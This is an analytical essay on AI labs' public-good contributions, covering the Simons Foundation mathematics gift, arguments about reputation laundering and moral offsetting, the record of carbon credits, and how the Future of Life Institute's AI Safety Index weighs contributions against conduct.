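On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a long-standing funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI's rapid advance into their field. The announcement followed weeks of anger at OpenAI.

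In September OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Stenlund (2026), in *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker*, two mathematicians said they had been close to a similar result and asked whether OpenAI had built on their work. OpenAI denied having access to their work. The Association for Human Mathematics accused the company of plagiarism. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error.

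Stenlund's Swedish headline describes the gift as an attempt to placate angry mathematicians. Euronews' *OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem by pledging $5 million* (2026) also links the gift to the backlash and quotes the association: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

The timing shows that OpenAI knew about the anger when the gift became public, so it presumably hoped for some goodwill, but it doesn't show that the anger caused the gift. The manuscripts had also created a great deal of work, which would have given even a company with no critics a reason to pay for help. Only about 42% of the main results came with material in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that people's ability to check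 and understand proofs may not keep up with the supply.

Anthropic's part in the gift is also hard to explain as making amends. The plagiarism accusation was against OpenAI, and one of the two mathematicians who complained, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic, though he had done this research privately. The Simons Foundation had its own interest in the subject. It had helped fund Lean's development, and *At the Simons Science Summit* (2026) shows that it was bringing people together to discuss AI in science by early August, before the dispute.

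Three organisations would normally need more than nine days to agree on something like this, so the talks probably began before OpenAI released the manuscripts, though they could still have followed the September dispute. A reporter could ask the Simons Foundation who approached whom and when, because if the talks started in the summer, the headlines were wrong about the motive.

Only part of the $15 million is cash. OpenAI pledged $5 million and is also providing models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to Claude as well as money, 凤凰网 reports. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) explains that the foundation will choose the recipients through a proposal process. This should stop either company from picking friendly reviewers. On 19 October the foundation also invited applications for *Targeted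 Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026), and an assessor should ask whether the $15 million pays for those grants.

Some of the work is arguably OpenAI's own job, because mathematicians expect anyone who posts a proof to have checked it first. An assessor could count workshops that explain the new methods as a public-good contribution, and treat checking OpenAI's own manuscripts as part of its core commercial conduct. The better test of whether OpenAI has listened to its critics will be whether its next batch of proofs credits earlier work properly and includes more Lean material.

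### Crary's argument about reputation laundering

Reputation laundering means using gifts to improve a public image that other conduct has damaged. The philosopher Alice Crary accused large AI companies of it at the Oxford Union in March 2026. In *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary (2026) argues that the industry's wealth depends on serious wrongs, including biased algorithms, the theft of intellectual property, the exploitation of workers in poorer countries and heavy use of energy and water. She says philanthropy hides these wrongs and makes the people who profit from them look like leaders in doing good.

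Her main target is longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's far future is a central moral priority, rather than fellowships or research grants. She argues that it lets companies portray building very powerful AI as philanthropy in itself, so important that current harms hardly count. In a longer talk that April, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), she quoted Elon Musk saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy." She wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education, and to protect university research in the humanities and social sciences.

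Crary accepts that some of the giving is well-intentioned, so the argument doesn't depend on bad motives. That makes it harder to dismiss, and *Hall of Mirrors* gives it some support, because a charity can help a donor politically without anyone at the charity intending to deceive. But Crary doesn't measure whether the labs' gifts have improved anyone's opinion of them, and Kang and colleagues' results suggest that making amends doesn't always work.

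Longtermism is also strange publicity for an AI company, because some of the people most worried about humanity's future are the labs' harshest critics. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wants AI research halted. Crary replies that this camp, too, draws attention away from present injustices. That may be true, but a campaign to shut the labs down does little to improve their reputations.

The best reply to Crary is that people can value what a gift does without giving the donor much credit, as with BP's money for the British Museum. Martin, Thapa and Aguinis (2024), in *Punishing the good?*, point out that many companies' social programmes are genuine and that some get an unfair label. If critics treat every gift as laundering, a company gets the same reputation whether it gives well, gives badly or keeps the money. Crary herself says that when companies abandon their conservation and safety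 projects, it is "worse than buffing one's public image with philanthropic polish".

A recipient can act on both arguments by taking the money while refusing naming rights and joint publicity, and by telling regulators about the grant whenever it comments on a rule. Crary also objects that this kind of giving favours results donors can measure over changes to the system that made them rich, a problem that no condition on a single grant can fix.

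## Deciding whether good works can offset harm

An offset is a good deed meant to cancel a harm done by the same party. People who defend a lab by pointing to its grants often rely on this idea without spelling it out. Suppose a lab releases a model that makes cyberattacks a little easier, and also pays for research on computer security. The argument that the grant cancels the harm needs four premises:

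1. The release causes a certain amount of harm, or a certain risk of it.
2. The grant prevents at least as much.
3. The lab would not have made the grant without the release, and did not already owe it to anyone.
4. A company does no wrong if its actions together leave the world no worse than if it had taken none of them.

If all four premises are true, the lab did no wrong by releasing the model. The first three depend mainly on evidence, but the fourth is a moral claim. Carbon emissions are the example that makes it look most plausible.

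### Why carbon is the best case

Broome (2012) argues in his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* that people in rich countries have a duty to bring their net emissions to zero. He cites a rough estimate that one such person's emissions in a year shorten other people's lives by a day or two in total. He considers this unjust, partly because people do it knowingly, mostly for their own benefit, and without compensating anyone. But someone who removes a tonne of carbon dioxide for every tonne they emit adds nothing to the atmosphere, and so does no harm through climate change.

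Carbon offsetting works because of four features of carbon dioxide, none of which applies when an AI lab tries to offset an unsafe chatbot with a literacy course. Every tonne warms the planet equally, whoever emitted it. The gas mixes throughout the atmosphere, so new trees in Kenya can make up for a flight from London. It lasts for centuries, so a short delay in removing it matters little. And people can, at least in principle, measure emissions and removals in the same unit.

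Broome's argument for carbon offsetting doesn't support a lab that tries to offset harm with some other kind of good. Offsetting a person's emissions costs a few hundred dollars a year and saves a day or two of life. A tuberculosis charity could use the same money to cure someone and add decades to their life. Broome still tells people to offset, because they owe it to the people they would otherwise harm, and curing a stranger doesn't meet that obligation.

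### Preventing a harm and making up for it

Broome describes offsetting emissions as "a way to avoid harming in the first place" rather than a form of compensation. He thinks compensation would be cheap but would fail, because the victims of one person's emissions are spread across the world and over centuries, and nobody knows how much each of them is due.

John, Askell and Wilkinson (2024), in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, use a simpler example to separate the possibilities. Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot and then tries to put things right:

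| What Hiroki does next | What it achieves |
|---|---|
| Catches the brick in time | Prevents the harm |
| Pays Gemma's hospital bill | Compensates the person he hurt |
| Gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet | Prevents similar harm to other people |
| Gives to UNICEF | Helps other people in a different way |

Gemma has nothing to complain about only if Hiroki catches the brick before it hits her. If he pays her bill, he has still hurt her, though refusing to pay would wrong her again. Most of the labs' public-good contributions resemble the gift to UNICEF. When the complaint is that a lab's own chatbot has already hurt someone, a grant for outside research on chatbot safety is closer to the bricklayers' charity.

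### From flights to murder

In *Ethics Offsets*, a January 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander asked how far offsetting could extend. He imagined a tourist who visits a dictatorship and gives its opponents enough money that the country's oppressed people would rather have both the visit and the donation than neither. He then considered a meat eater who pays for vegetarian advertising. At the prices he quoted, $1,000 would persuade 20 to 100 people to give up meat for a year, which would help animals much more than one person's change of diet.

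Alexander's last case was whether a millionaire may kill someone he dislikes if he offsets the murder by donating to charity. If charities can save a life for about $3,340, a millionaire who gives 100 times as much can be confident of saving at least one person. Alexander assumed away every side effect he could think of, including grieving relatives and wasted police time. The best objection he had left was that less scrupulous people might do the same.

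A reader called Ben A replied that only the person's own choice connects the good deed to the bad one. A traveller who cares about the climate could buy the offset and also cancel the flight, so by tying the offset to the flight he is "negotiating with himself". The same objection applies to a lab, which could usually have made the grant and also finished its safety tests.

Alexander also worried about what would happen if everyone did the same. If every meat eater paid for advertising against eating meat instead of giving it up, there would be nobody left to persuade. Likewise, if every lab funded outside safety research in place of its own safeguards, none of their products would be safe despite all the research.

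Two years later, in Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017), Alexander proposed that people can offset an action that merely makes the world worse, but not one that breaks a moral rule others rely on. He would accept a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon if its owner prevented 1.1 million tons elsewhere. But he would not let someone offset spitting in a stranger's face by donating to an anti-spitting fund, even though spitting does far less damage.

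This distinction helps in judging labs. A lab's electricity use makes the world slightly worse, so the lab might be able to offset it. Breaking a published promise to pause development is a different kind of act, because other people may have relied on the promise. Alexander himself called his answer "sort of hand-wavy". Its weakness is that it depends on which rules a society already has, and society has few settled rules about AI.

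### Wrong acts and overall records

Foerster, in *Moral Offsetting* (2019), distinguishes two ways a good deed might offset a wrong. It might make an otherwise wrong act permissible, or it might leave the act wrong but make up for it in the person's overall moral record.

He limits the term to cases in which some harm remains after the good deed, the person could have done the good without the harm, and the person does the good in order to offset the harm. By this definition, a carbon offset that prevents all the harm is not a moral offset at all. Foerster then asks which moral theories would let a good deed make a harmful act permissible:

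| Theory | Could a good deed make the harmful act permissible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do the most good you can | No | You could do the good deed without the harm |
| Do whatever would turn out best, given how you will really behave | Yes | You might not do the good deed otherwise |
| Do enough good over your whole life | Yes | The good deed raises the total |
| Do enough good with each act | No | Each act has to pass alone |
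| Follow the rules that would work best if people obeyed them | Probably not | Obeying a stricter rule would do more good |
| Follow the rules that would work best if people accepted them | Possibly | More people might keep an easier rule |
| Treat people as ends, never merely as means (Kant) | Mostly not | A good deed doesn't change how you treated the victim |

Under the second theory, a lab gets credit for being unwilling to do better, so assessors have a good reason not to use it. If they did, a lab could earn an offset by saying it will fund safety research only if it is allowed to release early.

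Foerster is more optimistic about overall records. He thinks a very good deed can outweigh a bad one if the person also cares about the people or animals it helps. Someone who gives solely to balance their own moral record deserves no praise for it, so the gift makes up for nothing. If that is their main motive but they also care somewhat about those they help, the gift must be much larger to outweigh the bad deed. An assessor who wants to know whether Google DeepMind has done more good than harm can therefore give AlphaFold a lot of weight. But AlphaFold is irrelevant to whether a particular chatbot was safe to release.

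He also describes "moral triaging", which is easy to confuse with offsetting. A person who won't manage to meet all their obligations can reasonably start with those that achieve the most for the least effort. A lab might fund a cheap, useful grant before it builds an expensive safeguard, but it still has to build the safeguard.

### Adding up results and respecting rights

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have a serious case for setting good against harm. A patient saved by a lab-funded drug matters as much as a user hurt by the lab's chatbot. An assessor who refuses to compare the two may end up preferring a company that does little harm and no good to one that saves thousands of lives. Offsetting can also be efficient, because people who find it easier to give money than to change their behaviour may achieve more by giving.

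But consequentialism doesn't excuse a lab that could have done the good without the harm. John and colleagues point out that the best option is nearly always to donate and not do the harmful act. They allow an exception when the harmful act pays for the donation, though they would call that choosing the lesser evil.

The exception partly applies to labs. Most of what they have pledged is shares, which have value only because the companies sell AI. If the gifts do enough good, they could justify running the business, but not each decision within it. For example, a lab that tests a model for another month will still have shares to give away.

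The opposing argument starts from rights. Broome describes a surgeon who kills a healthy visitor and uses her organs to save five patients. The surgeon has done more good than harm overall but has still done something terrible. John and colleagues imagine an arsonist who burns down a house with a family inside, then pays for fire safety in poor countries and prevents at least as many deaths. In both cases, the people who benefit can't waive the rights of the people who died.

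The same reasoning applies to the suits against OpenAI. If a court found the company responsible for Adam Raine's death, a grant for suicide prevention might save other teenagers, but it would not pay his parents what the company owed them.

The rights-based view has limits too. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Brian Berkey argues that a wrongdoer's duty to repair a wrong can sometimes give way to more urgent needs. If the victims are unjustly well off even after the wrong, the money that would compensate them might do more good fighting malaria. That could be ethically right, but a company shouldn't decide for itself that its victims are well off enough to bear the loss.

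John and colleagues also have a more general argument against offsetting a wrong with benefits to other people. If a large enough gift could make some minor wrong permissible, then a slightly larger gift should do the same for a slightly worse wrong, and so on, until a rich enough donor could offset murder. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to draw a sharp line between two almost identical wrongs or, as John and colleagues prefer, deny that even the minor wrong could be offset.

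A sharp line between harms a lab may offset and harms it may not can separate nearly identical acts, but this is less of a problem for an assessor than for a philosopher. Speed limits do the same, and they work well enough. An assessor can decide in advance which harms a lab may offset without claiming that the line marks a deep moral difference.

### Offsetting a harm and offsetting a risk

Even carbon offsets may not prevent harm in the way Broome described. Weather is chaotic, so a flight over the Atlantic and a new forest in the Congo will change where storms strike decades later, and therefore who lives and who dies. Broome himself has written about this instability. John and colleagues conclude that carbon offsets, like Hiroki's gift to the bricklayers' charity, hurt some people and spare others.

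The philosophers Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity answer that risk is what matters. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, they compare offsetting to a lottery in which the person whose ball is drawn from a bag is harmed. Shaking the bag just before the draw will probably change who is harmed, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to be harmed. They argue that the same is true of emitting carbon and removing the same amount at the right time. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, also accepts that offsets probably shift harm from some people to others, but argues that this need not be unjust.

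A late offset leaves some extra risk. Barry and Cullity start from Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions takes about six months of life from other people. If each offset takes effect a year late, and the gas would otherwise have stayed in the air for 1,000 years, the loss falls to about four hours. They calculate that 50 years of driving takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians alone.

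This answer is convincing for carbon, since almost everything people do, even pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing, changes who has accidents later. But John and colleagues show that leaving risk unchanged doesn't always make an act permissible. They imagine a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then throws the crowd a bulletproof vest. Nobody in the crowd is more likely to die than before, yet she has done wrong. Barry and Cullity don't claim that offsetting a risk removes every moral objection.

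In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Barry and Cullity use the example of boats on a polluted river to work out which offsets count. In their example, a motorboat trip releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream.

| What the boater also does | Does it offset the trip? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 units from the same river | Yes | Nobody's risk rises |
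| Removes 100 units from another river | No | The first town's risk still rises |
| Removes 100 units that the town had already paid him to remove | No | He owed the town that work anyway |
| Pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel an equally dirty trip | No | He has only taken Ned's place |

The last verdict is the most disputed. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, Berkey (2024) imagines a river that already contains 1,000 units of pollution. A boater and Ned would each add 100 units by going out. Removing 100 units costs $100, and Ned would stay at home for $50. If the boater goes out and spends $100 on removal, Ned goes out too and the river ends up with 1,100 units. If the boater instead pays Ned $50 to stay at home and spends $50 on removing 50 units, the river ends up with 1,050. Barry and Cullity would allow the first plan and forbid the second, although the second costs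 the same and is better for the town.

Berkey would let the boater pay Ned as long as the boater spends at least what it would cost to remove all his own pollution. The boater should spend the money in whatever way most reduces the town's risk.

This disagreement matters for labs because many of their contributions aim to make other companies safer. A lab that publishes a tool for testing rivals' models is like someone who pays Ned. Under Barry and Cullity's rule, publishing the tool can't excuse any risk from the lab's own release. Under Berkey's rule it could, but only if the lab spent at least as much as it would have cost to remove its own risk. Berkey's rule is better for an assessor because it doesn't discourage the plan that protects people most.

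### A release and a grant

The following numbers are invented. A lab releases a model that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, such as an attack that cuts off a region's electricity. The lab says that its grant for protecting power grids removes an equal chance:

risk left = risk the release adds − risk the grant removes

If both figures are right and refer to the same grid, no risk remains. Four changes to the example show how easily this result fails.

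**The estimates are uncertain.** Suppose 1 in 10,000 is the middle of three equally likely estimates for the release, and the other two are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The average is 3.7 in 10,000, because the high estimate raises it much more than the low one lowers it. If the grant also has an even chance of achieving nothing, it removes 0.5 in 10,000 on average, which leaves 3.2 in 10,000.

If the grant had the same three possible values as the release, the averages would cancel. But if the two were independent, the release would still have a one in three chance of adding more risk than the grant removed. Someone who cares only about averages could accept that. Since the lab probably made both estimates itself, an assessor could reasonably ask for a margin of safety.

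The people a release endangers may not be the people a grant protects. If the release endangers a power grid in India and the grant protects one in France, the total risk is unchanged, but people in India are worse off. A consequentialist might approve if the two disasters would be equally bad. Someone who takes rights seriously would say that the lab owes people in India a justification, and that protecting people in France doesn't provide one. The problem is smaller for a disaster that could reach almost anyone, such as a pandemic, though the grant may still protect some countries better than others.

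A grant does not offset the harm from a release if the lab would have made the grant anyway. If the grant was already in last year's budget, for example, people would have had its protection without the release, so the release leaves them 1 in 10,000 worse off. The same is true if a court settlement or a contract already required the lab to pay.

**The grant takes effect late.** If the risk from the release is spread evenly over five years and the grant starts to work after two, it removes only three-fifths of the risk.

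| Version | Risk added, per 10,000 | Risk removed, per 10,000 | Risk left, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the lab describes it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain estimates | 3.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Different people | 1 in India | 1 in France | 1 in India |
| Grant would have happened anyway | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grant works after two years | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Several of these problems could occur together. A late grant that also has an even chance of failing would remove only 0.3 in 10,000.

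### How carbon credits performed

Carbon credits are the largest practical test of offsetting. A project such as a protected forest earns a credit for each tonne of emissions its developers say it has prevented or removed, and companies buy the credits to set against their own emissions.

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, gathered 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all the credits ever issued. The studies used experiments or careful comparisons to estimate what would have happened without each project. The researchers then calculated:

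offset achievement ratio = reductions the studies found ÷ reductions the project claimed

| Project type | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |
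| All projects studied | Less than 16% |

*Carbon Offsetting* (2022) puts the price of offsetting an average American's emissions of more than 14 tonnes a year at just $210. If only 16% of the credits are real, the same person would need more than six times as many, costing about $1,300. Buying more wind credits might not help at all.

Probst and colleagues blame a system in which developers could choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions, some official methods were poor, and the rules tended to attract projects that would have gone ahead without the money. The researchers found no suitable studies of projects in waste management, industrial manufacturing or carbon capture, so some of the credits they left out may be better.

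The carbon market had a common unit, written standards and outside auditors, yet most of the credits in these studies didn't represent real emissions reductions. A lab that says its grant has cancelled a risk usually has none of those safeguards, so its figure probably overstates the benefit, even if the lab is honest.

### The United Nations rule

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the most widely accepted standard for companies, does not allow good works to offset harm to human rights. The Human Rights Council endorsed it unanimously. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's human rights and address any harm to those rights in which they are involved.

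Under the official commentary reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11*, a company may support human rights in other ways, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in its operations. Companies have to prevent or reduce the harm and, where appropriate, remedy it, whether or not national law requires them to.

For example, if a lab's product exposed users' private messages, the lab would have to fix the product and make amends to those users. Funding a digital rights charity would not answer the complaint.

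The principles are not a treaty, so a company can ignore them without breaking the law. They also don't cover every complaint about AI labs, since a slightly higher electricity bill is not normally a human rights violation. The commentary is still compatible with the kind of offset Broome defends, because someone who prevents a harm hasn't failed to respect anyone's rights.

### When an assessor may subtract a contribution

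An assessor may subtract a contribution from a harm if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The harm hasn't happened yet, and the lab's conduct breaks no law, promise or individual right.
2. The contribution reduces the same kind of harm.
3. It protects the same people, and reduces each group's risk by at least as much as the lab has raised it.
4. It takes effect no later than the danger does.
5. The lab would not have made it anyway, and did not already owe it.
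6. Someone independent of the lab has estimated both sides, and the low estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the high estimate of the harm.
7. The lab has not used the same contribution to offset anything else.

A contribution that is too small but meets the other conditions can earn partial credit. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that an offset that removes only some of the risks a person imposes still fulfills some of that person's duties to particular people.

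| Lab contribution | Harm it might offset | May an assessor subtract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent carbon removal | Emissions from the lab's data centres | Yes, if independent checks confirm the tonnes |
| Paying to fix flaws in widely used software before a release | Extra hacking risk from the model | Partly, for the systems that have installed the fixes |
| Paying for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Extra risk of a biological attack | Possibly in part, but the estimates would be very rough |
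| Safety fellowships | Risk from a model already on sale | No, because the benefits are late and uncertain |
| AlphaFold, literacy courses, health data | Any harm from a chatbot | No, because they address different problems |
| Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement | Copying books from pirate libraries | No, because it compensates for a past harm |

A "no" in the table doesn't reduce the value of the contribution. AlphaFold is just as useful to biologists whatever Google's chatbots do, and the authors are better off with Anthropic's money.

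Fixing vulnerable software is probably a lab's best opportunity to offset a risk from its own product. Suppose a lab finds that a new model can break into a common type of hospital server. It could pay for a fix, wait until most hospitals have installed it, and ask an outside tester to repeat the attack. Hospitals that haven't installed the fix would still face the extra risk, so the lab would need to protect them another way or keep that ability out of the released model.

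## Combining contributions and conduct in a score

Few contributions meet the conditions for a valid offset, but a scorecard that averages a lab's marks counts every contribution as one. A high mark for grants raises the average by the same amount whether the lab's low mark is for late paperwork or for skipping safety tests. An assessor who publishes a score therefore has to decide in advance how far a good mark on one item may make up for a bad mark on another.

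### Three ways to combine marks

A compensatory score allows a high mark on one item to make up for a low mark on another. A threshold rule sets a minimum for an item, whatever the marks on the others. Three formulas cover most of the options for a set of n marks:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

minimum = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

A lab with marks of 4 and 1 gets 2.5 from the arithmetic mean, 2 from the geometric mean and 1 from the minimum. With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on one item cancels a point lost on another. With the geometric mean, a mark becomes harder to offset as it approaches zero, and a mark of zero makes the whole score zero. The minimum allows no compensation. It works like applying the same threshold to every item, because a lab meets the threshold on all items only if its lowest mark does.

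In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income for each country. Under the arithmetic mean, a country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would tie with one scoring 0.7 on everything. The geometric mean gives the uneven country 0.62 and the even one 0.70.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. A poor country whose health system was collapsing could still improve its score with a little economic growth. Similarly, a lab that had 0.3 for transparency and 3.0 for testing could raise transparency to 0.6, let testing fall to 1.6, and still improve its overall score.

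### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. There are 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 |
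| Current Harms | 9 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 |
| Existential Safety | 4 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 |
| Information Sharing | 10 |

The institute's staff collect evidence for each indicator and send it to seven outside reviewers. Each reviewer grades only the domains that fit their expertise, and gives each company one letter grade per domain rather than per indicator. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. It averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

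The index's overall grade is the plain average of its domain grades. Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much a good indicator makes up for a bad one. This lets a reviewer treat one terrible incident as decisive, which a fixed formula might not allow. But nobody outside the panel can tell how much any single indicator counted, and the institute acknowledges that this discretion makes the grades less consistent.

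### How much credit contributions earn

The main place for public-good contributions in the index is "Supporting External Safety Research", one of the four indicators under Existential Safety. If every indicator in a domain had the same weight, its share of the total would be:

1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24, or about 4%

The index uses the American grade point scale, on which an F is worth 0 and an A is worth 4. A company that went from F to A on this indicator would gain 4 ÷ 24, or about 0.17 grade points, which is less than half of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. A change of 0.17 could reverse the order of only two pairs of adjacent companies in the ranking: Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and DeepSeek and Mistral.

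The reviewers had the following evidence for this indicator:

| Company | Mentoring | Money or credits | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own fellowship, and MATS | Usually $1,000 in credits per researcher | A few partners who test models before release |
| OpenAI | MATS | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, and up to $1,000 in credits per researcher | Trusted outside assessors |
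| Google DeepMind | MATS | A research fund of unconfirmed size | Possible for the fund's recipients |
| Meta | None found | None found | Outside evaluators, before the release of its Muse Spark model |
| xAI | None found | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Open weights, including versions saved during training |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | None found | None found | Open weights |

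The list leaves out OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which the company announced two months before the cut-off. It also leaves out Claude Corps, the teachers' academy and AlphaFold, because they aren't safety research. OpenAI's $7.5 million grant appears both here and under the company's strategy for existential safety, so a reviewer who didn't notice the repetition could give OpenAI credit for it under two of the domain's four indicators.

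### Open weights on both sides of the score

The Future of Life Institute describes the open-weight releases of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as "de facto deep access" for researchers. It has counted public weights this way for at least a year. Its *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed them as deep access for Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Another indicator, in the Current Harms domain, covers whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning (further training by users), and the same releases count against a company there. They count in its favour again on a third indicator, which covers privacy, because users can keep their data to themselves.

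With equal weights inside each domain, research access would make up 1/24 of the total, and fine-tuning and privacy 1/54 each, so the index would slightly favour releasing model weights. But Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-source efforts like its own, because businesses that use its models can add whatever safety controls they need. A test of the unmodified model would miss those controls. However, Mistral had also published no safety framework, and its model refused only 40% of the improper requests in AIR-Bench, a test based on regulations and company policies. The seven other companies with results scored between 77% and 94%. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, scored highest.

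The institute also hasn't applied the credit evenly. Alibaba Cloud gets credit for its Qwen models even though it keeps the weights of its most capable one private. OpenAI and Google also release open-weight models while keeping the weights of their most capable ones private, but the evidence on research access includes neither OpenAI's gpt-oss nor Google's Gemma.

Any credit for open weights may also need to shrink over time. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a post last updated in January 2025, said that all releases up to then seemed fine but that releasing weights would probably become dangerous as models grew more powerful.

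### Three companies under three rules

The domain letters are public, so anyone can recompute the overall grades with a different formula. The number after each letter is its value in grade points.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Current Harms | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) | D− (0.7) |
| Safety Frameworks | B− (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | C− (1.7) |
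| Existential Safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | F (0) |
| Governance and Accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | D+ (1.3) |
| Information Sharing | B+ (3.3) | B− (2.7) | D+ (1.3) |

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Geometric mean of the letters | 2.45 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Minimum | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Published score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 |

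The means of the letter grades don't match the published scores because the letters are rounded, apparently downwards. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's summary, although it is much closer to a B− (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the tables but a C+ in one sentence of the full report.

For Anthropic and OpenAI, switching to the geometric mean changes little, because neither company has a grade near zero. Using the minimum gives them the same score, since both have a D+ for Existential Safety.

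Meta's single F has a much larger effect, bringing both its geometric mean and its minimum down to zero whatever it does in the other five domains. If Anthropic's D+ became an F, its geometric mean and minimum would also fall to zero, but its arithmetic mean would fall only from 2.55 to 2.33, still higher than OpenAI's.

Six of the nine companies have an F for Existential Safety, so both the geometric mean and the minimum would give them zero. Meta, with a published score of 1.32, would tie with Mistral, which has 0.33. Readers couldn't tell from either rule which of the six were improving.

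The zeros may be a result of rounding. If the institute rounds down, an F can stand for any mark below 0.7, and the gap between Meta's 1.05 and its published 1.32 suggests that its true mark was above zero. If that mark were 0.5, Meta's geometric mean would be about 1.05 instead of 0. It is therefore better to calculate a geometric mean from unrounded marks, or to give the lowest grade a small positive value.

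The three rules also reward different improvements:

| Improvement by Anthropic | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety from D+ to C− | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Information Sharing from B+ to A− | +0.07 | +0.05 | 0 |

Publishing more documents is usually easier than working out how to control a very powerful system, so under the arithmetic mean, a company that cares about its score would probably publish more documents.

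### Anthropic's first place and its military work

Anthropic received the highest grade for Current Harms, a B−, even though the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". They cited a reported link to an attack on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The Washington Post's reporting suggested that Claude may have been involved in the targeting while running inside a military system built with the contractor Palantir.

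Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the system had been used. He also said the use didn't violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

The same indicator includes conduct that counts in Anthropic's favour. In February 2026 the company refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk. One reviewer praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines".

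Military use is one of nine indicators in its domain, so with equal weights it would make up 1/54 of the total. Dropping from an A to an F on this indicator would lower a company's score by 0.07 points, far less than Anthropic's lead of 0.38. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from the ranking about how the panel judged military work. The panel may also have treated companies unevenly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, but according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

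An assessor with a threshold rule would have to write down a requirement and apply it to every lab. For example, the requirement might be that a lab can find out how its model was used whenever a military operation kills civilians. Anthropic would not have met it in June, by Amodei's account. OpenAI and Google, which have agreements covering classified military networks, might not meet it either, but the assessor would have to ask them to find out.

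### A scorecard from a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It also campaigns for regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, complained in the institute's press release for the previous edition, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding safety standards.

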